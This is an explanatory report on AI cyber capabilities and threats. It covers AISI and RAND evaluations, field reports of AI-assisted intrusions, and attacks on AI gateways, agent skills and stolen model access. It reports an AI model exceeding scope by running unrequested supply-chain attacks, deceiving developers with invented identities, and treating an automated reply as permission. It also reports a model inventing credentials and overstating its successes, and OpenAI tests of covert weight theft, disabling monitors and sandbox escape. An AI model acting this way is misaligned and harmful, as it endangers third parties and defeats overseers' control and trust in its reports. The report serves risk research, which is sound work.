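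The designation concerns what the model can do with the right tools and access, which most customers don't have. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tested the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who got past the refusals would still face OpenAI's separate screening and monitoring.

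### A hardened network with no planted route

The Last Ones was an easy target, with deliberate weaknesses and nobody defending it. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder simulation, Zero Energy. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The US security company SpecterOps helped build the simulation, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

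The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection monitors individual computers for malicious activity. AISI gave the models one goal, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. It didn't plant a route through the defences, so the models had to work out their own.

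Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

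AISI intended the models to break into outward-facing machines first, but a setup error let them reach protected internal services directly, although without login details. The result is therefore good evidence about what these models can do once inside a network, but weak evidence about whether they can get in.

AISI also made the test easier by disabling the models' safeguards and turning off a set of Windows security features because they didn't work well in the simulation. The machines lacked updates released from September 2026 onwards. However, Help Net Security notes that a larger budget, better software around the model or a person steering it could improve the results.

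Zero Energy is directly relevant to the second condition in OpenAI's definition of Critical, because the models received only a goal and planned the attack themselves. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier simulations. However, the target was a small simulated network that nobody was defending.

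### Attacks that the testers did not request

AISI also tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside an exercise without being told to. It placed the model in simulations of difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that would normally block such activity.

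In these simulations, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and submitted malicious code to open-source projects. It also used fake accounts to dispute security reviews that had correctly identified the problem. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval.

The rate depends heavily on the instructions. In separate AISI results in the system card, which was published before the 29.2 percent figure, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) when they explicitly ruled it out.

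It is also uncertain how far the behaviour would carry over to real systems. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it may have been more likely to attack targets it judged to be fake. In the version the system card describes, other language models wrote the response to every command, so the test can show what a model would attempt, but not whether the malicious code would work or whether human developers would believe the fake identities. However, in July 2026, agents in one of AISI's own tests took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

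The models' order was reversed in one of OpenAI's tests. The company placed a tempting but forbidden target beside very hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into it in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. Which model appears more dangerous therefore depends on the test scenario, and neither percentage is a general rate of misbehaviour.

No hostile user ordered these simulated attacks, so they are mainly evidence about accidents. They also show that Astra can plan a supply-chain attack, including the deception, without instructions from an expert. A hostile user who got past the safeguards could ask it to do the same.

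### RAND's trial with people

AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial with 157 participants, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of them, chosen at random, could use AI tools and the other half could not, so the two groups should be alike except in their access to AI.

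The participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds. They worked through three complete attack chains, with tasks in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The AI tools included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Access to AI made no clear difference to how many people completed a chain. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it among novices, and 5 points higher among technical participants. RAND describes the evidence that novices gained more as limited because its estimates were generally not statistically significant, meaning that differences of this size could easily have arisen by chance. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

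Even a gain as large as 18 points is uncertain, partly because the trial was small. Suppose 80 participants were novices, split evenly between the two groups, and about 30 percent of them finished. The margin of error on the difference would then be about 20 percentage points either way, so the true effect of AI could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than double the gain that RAND observed. A result that isn't statistically significant in a trial of this size doesn't show that AI made no difference.

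Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. They are also harder to interpret, because they leave out everyone who failed. For example, if AI helped some weaker novices finish, but slowly, their times would make AI look less useful than it was.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, and RAND found weaker evidence of a boost across all the tasks. RAND thinks AI gave novices some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Defenders could therefore face more people who attempt attacks and persist with them, even if few succeed.

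Refusals slowed people down and reduced the benefit of AI. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40 percent of those people needed three or more follow-ups. That is about one in five of all those with AI, or roughly 16 people. RAND's figures don't show how many people the safeguards stopped.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

RAND soon gave the same challenges to the coding agent Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, instead of to people (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the original trial had eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a process got stuck.

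| | Aguirre and colleagues | Sperisen and colleagues | AISI's Zero Energy, as reported by Help Net Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 2025 models | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Who chose the steps | People, half of them with AI | The agent | The agent |
| Safeguards | On, with frequent refusals | Those of a public product | Off |
| Defences | Passive systems | Passive systems | Automated protection, no security staff |
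| Result | No clear gain from AI | Every challenge solved | Solved in every completed run |

RAND used the same challenges both times, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap between its two results. But the second test used newer models and had an agent do the work instead of a person consulting a chatbot. To separate these effects, researchers would have to run the 2025 models as agents or give people the 2026 models as chatbots.

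Newer models probably account for part of the gap. The best chatbots in the trial dated from August 2025, while the second test reflects what models could do in April 2026. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, it would have roughly tripled over those eight months. Some challenges that were just out of reach in 2025 would then have become manageable.

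The user's own limitations probably explain another part. A novice with a chatbot has to know what to ask, follow the answer correctly, recognise when something has failed and describe the failure to the chatbot. An agent does all of this itself, so the user's skill and patience matter much less.

The tests also measure success differently. A trial compares the average results of two groups, so it needs many participants and tasks of suitable difficulty. When almost everyone in both groups fails, as on RAND's harder chains, the trial can't show how much AI helped. In a test of a model alone, one successful run can show that an attack is possible. Testers can also disable the model's safeguards and give it a large budget, which shows what it could do in favourable conditions but not what an ordinary customer would get from it.

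For attacks on AI companies, the most important gap is that RAND studied people below the level of expert hackers, whereas a frontier laboratory's most worrying opponents are probably skilled. The weak result is therefore little reassurance about states. Zero Energy does not fill the gap either, because AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a risk assessment has to consider whether attackers would adopt a model for a given task and how much harm would follow, as well as how much the model would help them. When they tested frontier models as cybersecurity assistants, the models complied with most requests but were only moderately accurate. An attacker who already has a reliable method would have little reason to switch to such an assistant.

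### What the simulations leave out

The most important omission from these tests is defenders who respond to an attack. In The Last Ones, a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm, whereas staff at a real company can respond to one by disconnecting a machine, resetting passwords and looking for other traces of the intruder.

An attacker's overall chance of success depends on both the success rate per attempt and whether defenders notice the failures. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts. If nobody notices the failures, it can keep trying until it gets in. If each failure has a 50 percent chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good, the overall chance of success falls to about 46 percent (0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.5)). If every failure alerts them, it falls to 30 percent. Inexpensive retries therefore help an attacker less against a watchful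 company.

Irregular separately tested models on evading defences. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 52 percent, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. Astra scored 100 percent on network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. There were only 22 tasks across the three areas, but the results suggest that evasion had improved less than the other skills.

Zero Energy partly resembled a defended network. Its automated endpoint protection did not stop either Astra model, but no security team was there to investigate the models' activity, which lasted 15 hours or more. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

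Simulations also leave out things that would help an attacker. Zero Energy has no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in a real company. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. In line with this, the NCSC urges organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to take old systems offline if they can't monitor or update them properly.

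### How closely the tests resemble an AI company

Of AISI's simulated networks, Zero Energy is the most like an AI company because it keeps valuable research in a separate, protected section. But it runs entirely on the fictional company's own machines, while AI developers also depend on cloud services and large computing clusters. The exercise also ends when the model gains control of the research section, whereas someone stealing a frontier model's weights would still have to find them and move terabytes of data out unnoticed.

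The OpenAI system card describes a test that reproduces the company's services for access control, storage and directing requests to models. Testers told Astra to complete an ordinary coding task while secretly carrying out a harmful one, such as transferring protected weights or disabling monitoring. When a monitor built for the test could see both the model's reasoning and its actions, Astra almost never succeeded undetected. OpenAI's regular monitoring was less reliable and sometimes failed to give the incident the top priority that alerts the security team.

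Astra already had legitimate access to the company's code in that test, so the test is more like an attack by a dishonest employee, or by an intruder who has taken over a coding agent, than an outsider's attempt to break in. It is still relevant to outside attacks because an intruder who gets into an AI company may find such agents already running there.

Another OpenAI test used software similar to what the company uses to contain its agents and control their internet traffic. Astra broke through in 10 of 22 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol in one, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. OpenAI says it has further layers of protection behind this software, so a flaw in one piece would not by itself let an attacker through.

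## Reports of attackers using AI against all kinds of target

Field reports describe what attackers have done with AI, while controlled tests measure what models can do when researchers give them a task. Field reports are usually less detailed because their publishers decide how much evidence to release. In November 2025, people still supervised the AI in the most advanced reported campaign. A year later, Google described a system that turned software patches into attacks without human involvement.

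### GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code to spy on about 30 targets. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, classifies the campaign as having caused actual harm because some of the break-ins succeeded.

Claude's share of 80 to 90 percent refers to the hands-on tasks of the intrusions, not the decisions. Suppose an intrusion takes 1,000 commands from an AI agent and five decisions from a person, such as which organisation to attack and which data to take. The AI would have done over 99 percent of the steps, but the intrusion would stop without the person.

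Anthropic also found that Claude invented credentials and overstated its successes, which made the operators' work harder because they could not rely on its reports. A program can easily check a password by trying it, but judging whether stolen files are as valuable as reported is harder to automate.

Outside researchers doubted the published evidence. Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as network addresses that other defenders can use to look for the same intruder. The press was divided about what the campaign meant. In headlines collected by the AI Incident Database, one outlet called it the first large-scale autonomous espionage campaign, while another objected that it "still required a ton of human work".

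Anthropic was well placed to know that hackers had misused Claude, because the hackers' requests passed through its systems. The 80 to 90 percent figure is less certain, because a provider may not see what hackers do by hand or with other tools, and so could overestimate its model's share of the work.

### Early agents and a criminal zero-day

Also in November 2025, Google reported the first malware families that use a language model while they run, among them PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. Unlike most malware, which carries all its instructions with it, these programs can request new code from a model after they reach the victim's computer, partly to disguise themselves from security software. Google considered the technique promising for attackers but still at an early stage. In February 2026, Google said attackers were only "beginning to show interest" in building agents to help develop malware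 and tools.

By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen a suspected China-linked group use agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One agent kept a record of what it had learned about the target's systems and used it to choose the next scanning tool. Another set of agents looked for flaws and checked whether they were real. Google did not report a completed theft in this case.

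The same report described the zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. Several prominent cybercriminals had planned to use it together in a mass attack. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers, but the attackers would still have needed valid passwords. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

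Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. Google was highly confident that a model had helped the criminals find and exploit the flaw, but did not believe they had used Gemini.

The style of a script is better evidence of how someone wrote it than of how they found the flaw. A skilled person could have found the flaw by hand and then asked a model to write the code. Frontier models are good at spotting this kind of flaw, so it is plausible, but unproven, that AI found it.

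### The six-hour credential theft

Google Threat Intelligence Group's next report, published on 8 September 2026, included a case of mass credential theft. In the second quarter of the year, a financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it as a base for stealing passwords and access keys from others. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attacker planned, built and carried out the operation in less than six hours.

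The attacker gave an AI coding chatbot a simple prompt and a set of written instructions for the agents. The agents then managed the scans, fixed errors and changed the network addresses they worked from. They obtained thousands of credentials. The traffic came from the victim's own cloud infrastructure, so other companies would have found it harder to tell apart from ordinary activity.

The attacker had prepared the agents' instructions in advance, so the six hours may not include the time it took to write them. But an attacker can reuse instructions, so a second campaign could start without that work. CyberInsider reports that Google considered it significant how quickly and independently the agents combined hacking techniques, but saw nothing new in the techniques themselves.

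In another case from the September report, Google found an exposed server running a platform called Recon, which could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets. The report also describes a China-linked espionage group that tried but failed to build an agent that would observe a target and decide what to do next.

UNC6508, another China-linked group, ran a model inside hacked cloud accounts during its campaign against US medical facilities, according to ITPro. No provider can report on the use of models that attackers host themselves, so the record of such use may be incomplete.

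### exploit_agent and the change in Google's view

Google Threat Intelligence Group published its account of exploit_agent on 16 November, after finding the system on an exposed staging server, a machine where developers prepare software before using it. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* describes how the system compared a web application's code before and after a patch, identified the flaw the patch had fixed, drafted an exploit and ran it. It used several models, some from commercial providers and some running locally. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that a note in one of the system's files described the project as a pilot.

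The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for the later stages of an intrusion. Some scripts guessed passwords. Others planted web shells or removed ones that rival attackers had left. A web shell is a malicious script that gives an attacker remote control of a web server.

NDTV points out that Google did not name the operator or say how many victims there were. Google also did not explicitly establish that an exploit written by the agents led to the data theft. The server is therefore strong evidence that hackers automated the work from patch to attack, but weaker evidence that agents carried out entire intrusions.

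In September, Google had not seen any attacker run an end-to-end system that found and exploited zero-days in real targets, though it described agents that coordinated established tools with much less human help. But in November, it said that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time".

The two statements are compatible because exploit_agent worked on n-days, where the patch points to the flaw, while someone looking for a zero-day may have to search the whole program. In November, Google reported a smaller role for people, but its evidence did not include an automated system for finding and exploiting zero-days.

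Several of these cases became known as "the first" of their kind, but each was first at something different.

| Case | Date disclosed | What was new | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL | November 2025 | Malware that uses a language model while it runs | An early-stage technique |
| GTG-1002 | November 2025 | A spying campaign in which AI did most of the hands-on work | People still supervised the campaign |
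| Criminal zero-day | May 2026 | A zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI | Google inferred the use of AI from the code and may have prevented the attack |
| exploit_agent | November 2026 | Automation of the work from patch to attack | It exploited patched flaws, and its link to the stolen data is unproven |

Press coverage sometimes broadened these claims. Otto's headline, like many similar ones, called the exploit_agent case the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Google's statement about removing people from the loop covered only finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which is just part of an intrusion.

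### ARTEX and other ready-made frameworks

Attackers do not have to build a system like exploit_agent. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, and developers have published free frameworks in which AI agents do much of this work. The agents can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities, and they change tactics based on the target's responses. A criminal can download the same software and use it against a company that has not agreed to a test.

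The ARTEX framework has drawn the most attention. On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised organisations on dealing with intrusions that used ARTEX or similar tools. On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX which, according to Help Net Security, warned that attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, technology, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors.

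The FBI's warning is useful evidence because the bureau has no security product to sell. But a list of sectors shows how widely attackers have tried the tool, not how often they broke in or how much of each attack the agents carried out.

TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that Google also confirmed that attackers have used two other frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, against live targets. From August to early October, one attacker used a customised version of PentAGI to probe many Asian organisations for weaknesses. Criminals and suspected Chinese spies have experimented with such tools, and Google found evidence that one China-linked group was building its own, probably for espionage.

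In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) counted 154 open-source frameworks for AI-driven hacking and found reports of real attacks using only 14 of them, about 9 percent. The reports involved 26 groups of attackers, and seven of the frameworks had links to confirmed breaches. Investigators do not always identify the tool used in an attack, so the true numbers could be higher.

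### Attacks on governments

Several governments have said that attacks on them involved AI. According to ITPro's *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI*, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions used AI, and the Canadian government said AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure. Spain reported its first hack by an AI agent in September. The AI Incident Database lists a case in which suspected China-linked hackers reportedly used agents to break into Taiwanese government systems and take personnel records.

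On 4 December, the New York Times reported that unnamed officials suspected attackers of using AI against US agencies. This is weaker evidence than a public statement by the victim, because readers cannot tell what the officials based their suspicion on. The attacks should not count as documented AI-run attacks unless an agency or investigator publishes more.

Even a confirmed statement that attackers "used AI" does not show whether AI assisted the attack or ran it. Of these government cases, only the Spanish and Taiwanese ones specifically mention agents.

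### A dataset of 289 reports

Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and technology, built *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a dataset of published reports, to find out how much attackers use AI. By 17 November 2026, it contained 289 reported attacks since January 2023. Each entry is one operation that a model provider, security firm, government or news outlet said used AI or was credibly suspected of using it.

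The dataset grades the evidence that attackers used AI:

- Confirmed (146 entries) means that the model provider, victim, government or main investigator states that attackers used AI and offers evidence, such as the provider's records or recovered prompts.
- Strong (110 entries) means that a credible security firm or agency infers the use of AI from traces, such as the style of the code.
- Suspected (33 entries) means that AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on an attacker's own claim.

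By these definitions, the criminal zero-day from May would count as "strong", because Google inferred from the code that AI was used. The New York Times report would probably count as "suspected".

A provider's own statement with evidence is enough for an entry to be graded confirmed, so a confirmed entry may have no independent confirmation. Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 of the 146 confirmed entries lack a second independent publisher.

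The dataset also records how much of each attack AI carried out. Even in this collection of AI-related attacks, AI assisted a person in about two-thirds of the entries (197). It was semi-autonomous in 67 and ran on its own in 25.

The share of reports in which AI did some of the attack work itself has risen quickly, from none of the 27 reports from 2024 to 13 of 80 from 2025 (16 percent) and 79 of 177 from 2026 (45 percent). The total, 92, equals the combined number of autonomous and semi-autonomous entries, so the yearly figures seem to include attacks in which people still played a substantial part. The number of AI-run attacks is probably between 25 and 92.

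The dataset's definition of a cyberattack covers more than breaking into computers. Its entries include a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a romance scam that used AI-generated images of Brad Pitt, and a deepfake video call that targeted the engineering firm Arup. It also includes failed attempts, such as a phone call that imitated the voice of Ferrari's chief executive. Each operation counts once, so that call counts as much as a campaign that breaches a hundred companies.

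The dataset also leaves out every attack that nobody noticed or wrote up, and Miessler acknowledges that it omits some published cases and contains errors about others. The increase from 27 reports in 2024 to 177 in less than 11 months of 2026 could reflect more attacks, more attention to AI or both.

More attention alone would not necessarily raise the share of reports in which AI did attack work, because people would also report more cases where AI only assisted. But publishers may favor the most autonomous attacks because they are more newsworthy. The rise from 0 to 45 percent is therefore good evidence that attackers have used agents in real attacks, though it does not reliably show how common this is among all attacks.

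### The publishers' interests

Most of the detailed reports come from companies that sell AI models, security services or both. This affects which cases reach the public and how publishers describe them. A provider can see misuse of its own models more easily than misuse of a competitor's models or of a model running on an attacker's computer. The *AI Hacking Incidents* dataset names the model in only 119 of its 289 entries.

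A model provider has mixed incentives when it reports misuse of its own model. Disclosing GTG-1002 let Anthropic present itself as vigilant and its model as powerful, but it also meant admitting that hackers had got past its safeguards. Anthropic's report that Claude invented credentials deserves some extra trust because it made the model look less capable.

Google provides AI models and sells security services, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasise the threat. In its May report, Google invites readers to request a demonstration of its threat-intelligence service and promotes the AI tools it uses to find and repair flaws. However, it has also published important caveats, including its September statement that it had not seen fully automated zero-day attacks.

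Security firms differ on how much attacks have increased, if at all. ITPro reports that a Reuters survey of 16 firms found increases in breaches of 30 to 100 percent over the previous year. Sygnia, which helps companies respond to attacks, said it had turned away as many victims on one day in late October as in the first half of the year. Sophos reported no change in its number of incidents, though its billable hours rose, and Huntress reported no increase.

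The answers from Sophos and Huntress are informative because security firms have little commercial reason to play down demand. Rapid7, another security firm, had 41 percent more incidents, but its vice president, Christiaan Beek, said only low-level attacks had increased while severe ones had held steady. The survey counted breaches of all kinds, so it cannot show how many involved AI. A wave of serious software flaws in October would have given attackers more opportunities with or without AI.

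Government statements can also be self-interested. An official whose department has lost data may prefer to blame an advanced AI attack rather than an old system that nobody updated. These statements are most useful when they include technical evidence that other investigators can examine.

### Known weaknesses, speed and noise

The attacks on record mostly exploit weaknesses that organisations already know how to fix. Google's November report found that the mechanics of intrusions had not changed, and that attackers still relied on stolen credentials and unpatched systems. exploit_agent worked only on websites whose owners had not installed a patch, and even the criminal zero-day required the attacker to already have a password.

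Attackers also use AI to exploit people, another familiar weakness. A suspected North Korean group attacked cryptocurrency organisations by posing as recruiters, using profile photos that carried Google's SynthID watermark for AI-generated images. The fake recruiters sent their targets to bogus meeting sites and persuaded them to run malicious "diagnostic" scripts. AI made the recruiters more convincing, but the attack still depended on an employee following a stranger's instructions.

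The biggest change is that defenders have less time to respond. In August 2026, an attacker began exploiting two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, four days after their disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations. The security company GreyNoise believes the attacker probably used AI to build and test the exploits and to assemble a list of targets. TechRadar reports that the attacker gained administrative control of the victim's network within minutes of getting in. A company that installs patches once a month would often be too late.

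John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, expects criminals to prefer "attacks that are faster than we can respond to". Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. This is consistent with his expectation, but one month is a small sample and the figures do not isolate the effect of AI. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, which could increase the number that become public.

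The faster attacks have so far been easier to detect. Google says that the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" because they leave traces in network traffic and code. After two PHP patches came out on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work also appeared online. Google attributes such exploits to language models. The security community had to check each one to find out whether it was real.

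The ready-made frameworks are noisy, so they are better suited to mass crime than to espionage. A criminal who scans thousands of organisations can still succeed if many of them notice, as long as a few do not react in time, but a single alarm can end the operation of a spy who wants to stay inside one well-guarded company for months. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier as the models behind them improve.

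## Reported attacks on AI companies and AI systems

In 2026, criminals repeatedly attacked AI software and stole access to AI models. The reports usually explain how the attackers got in, and often what they took, but few say the attackers used AI. Many of the victims were businesses that use AI rather than laboratories that develop it.

### LiteLLM and the TeamPCP campaign

A company that uses models from several providers often sends its requests through an AI gateway, a program that passes each request to the right model. The gateway stores the company's access key for each provider, which works like a password for software. An attacker who takes over the gateway can steal all the keys at once and may be able to read the requests and responses that pass through it. Popular gateway software is an even better target, because one malicious update can steal keys from every company that installs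 it.

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway with more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*. On 24 March 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP published two versions containing hidden malware that stole credentials, tried to spread to other machines and installed backdoors. OpenSourceMalware, whose researchers were among those who found the malicious code, reports that the group had taken over the account that published the package. The malware ran every time Python started on an affected machine, even for programs unrelated to LiteLLM.

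The download figure works out to about 130,000 an hour, so a malicious release can reach many machines even if it stays up only briefly. But the figure overstates the number of possible victims, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and many users stay on older versions.

LiteLLM was one of several targets that month. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to 19 March, when the attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, they tampered with products from the security company Checkmarx on 23 March and compromised LiteLLM the next day. Malicious versions of another package, Telnyx, followed on 27 March. Most of these targets were general developer tools, which suggests TeamPCP was looking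 for widely used software with access to secrets and had no special interest in AI.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that the attackers stole cloud keys and GitHub access tokens from software build systems, then made money from them by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs. Google gives no total for the losses, but its Mandiant unit responded to numerous incidents connected with the campaign. Victims had to clean up whether or not anyone used their keys. The security company Sonatype advised them to replace every credential the malware might have reached and, in many cases, to rebuild the affected systems.

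Google does not report that TeamPCP used AI. The group could have asked a chatbot for help with its code without leaving an obvious trace, but hijacking an account and publishing a tampered package are old techniques that don't require AI.

Attackers have also broken into gateways directly. In one case that Google investigated, an intruder exploited a flaw in a company's LiteLLM gateway. The flaw let an attacker turn ordinary access keys into an administrator's credentials, according to Le Café du Geek's *LLMjacking*, a French summary of Google's findings. The security company Brandefense argues that companies should protect gateways as carefully as the systems that check employees' identities. It says companies often treat gateways as development tools and leave them reachable from the internet with default settings.

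### Malicious skills and altered settings

AI agents give attackers another way into a user's computer, because users let the agents run commands and open files. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that users can extend with skills, which are packages of instructions and code for particular tasks. In early February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, reported that attackers were distributing malware disguised as OpenClaw skills. Once installed, such a skill could download further malware or search the computer for data to steal.

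Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that even a skill written without malicious intent may expose passwords if it is written carelessly, and malware or a malicious skill can then collect them. It also says that defenders find it hard to tell malicious skills from legitimate ones. OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill in its public marketplace and approve it, attach a warning or block it.

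Google does not name a group behind the malicious skills or say how many people the skills harmed. It considers the method opportunistic, since attackers publish a skill and wait for someone to install it. The method is therefore poorly suited to attacking a specific laboratory, unless an employee there happens to install the skill on a work computer.

The abuse of Claude Code was more targeted. It was part of the attacks on cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe in which a suspected North Korean group posed as recruiters. Help Net Security reports that after getting in, the attackers changed the Claude Code settings files in the victims' internal code repositories so that starting Claude Code also downloaded a backdoor. Because developers share repositories, one altered file could affect several people's computers.

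According to Google's report, as quoted by the Hindustan Times, the attackers used a built-in feature that lets an agent run commands automatically. They did not have to deceive the model or find a flaw in it. They also created access tokens and named them after Microsoft Copilot, another AI assistant, to make the tokens look routine. An administrator who expects AI tools to hold such tokens is less likely to question a new one.

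These attacks were AI-assisted because the fake recruiters' profiles used AI-generated photographs, but nothing in Google's account suggests that AI agents chose the steps of the intrusion. The attackers used the AI system to reach other firms.

### Stolen access to models

LLMjacking, the trade in stolen model access, has caused the best-documented losses. Google and Mandiant described several cases in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026). Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before the victim cut off access. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) lists victims in financial services, retail, technology and transport across North America, South America and Asia Pacific.

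The intruders most often got in with stolen or exposed cloud credentials. Some also collected model keys that developers had left in public code on GitHub. One group, which Google calls UNC6993, used a badly configured account key to enter a victim's cloud system. It also ran a fake sign-up page that tricked people into pasting data from an active login, so it did not need their passwords or two-factor codes. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that the group tried to create more keys and turn on related services in victims' accounts, and that it quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges.

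A company that makes little use of AI can still become a victim, because an attacker may need only a cloud account that can buy AI services. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder who used an exposed GitHub token to enter a cloud account, enabled AI services there and requested a higher GPU quota.

Google found that some groups specialise in breaking in, while others run "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen access and resell it. A mixer works much like a legitimate gateway but uses other people's keys. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one called Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250.

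An attacker supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, running up a bill of nearly $1 million for the victim. Jet Night would need to sell roughly 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 each to cover that bill. This supports Google's view that the service can profit only by using stolen keys. It also means the criminals earn far less than their victims lose.

Resold access could make AI-run attacks easier, because the provider sees the victim's account instead of the attacker's. It also lets buyers whom providers keep banning use the models again. A buyer who could have an ordinary account might save little money, however. Mixers charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, so the 100 million tokens that AISI allows a model in The Last Ones would cost between $10 and $2,500, while AISI's own long runs with Claude Opus cost about $85.

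There is some direct evidence that attackers use AI. TechRadar reports that one intruder installed a backdoor that used a language model to work out how to carry out its instructions, then ran commands on the victim's machine. This goes beyond asking a chatbot for advice, but it does not establish that AI chose most of the steps in the theft. Still, the six-hour credential theft that Google reported in September suggests that agents could supply this market.

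### Mass probing of exposed AI servers

Some attackers look for AI servers that anyone on the internet can reach instead of using stolen keys. Techzine reported tens of thousands of attacks in what it called the first large-scale LLMjacking campaign, which it linked to silver.inc, a marketplace for resold access. By the end of January 2026, 60 percent of the attack traffic came from a separate operation with a different aim.

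That operation was searching for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. Such a server may let a model read source code, query a customer database or run commands. An intruder who finds one unprotected may be able to do the same, and can then move from that one server into the rest of the network. Techzine describes the probing as preparation for this kind of movement.

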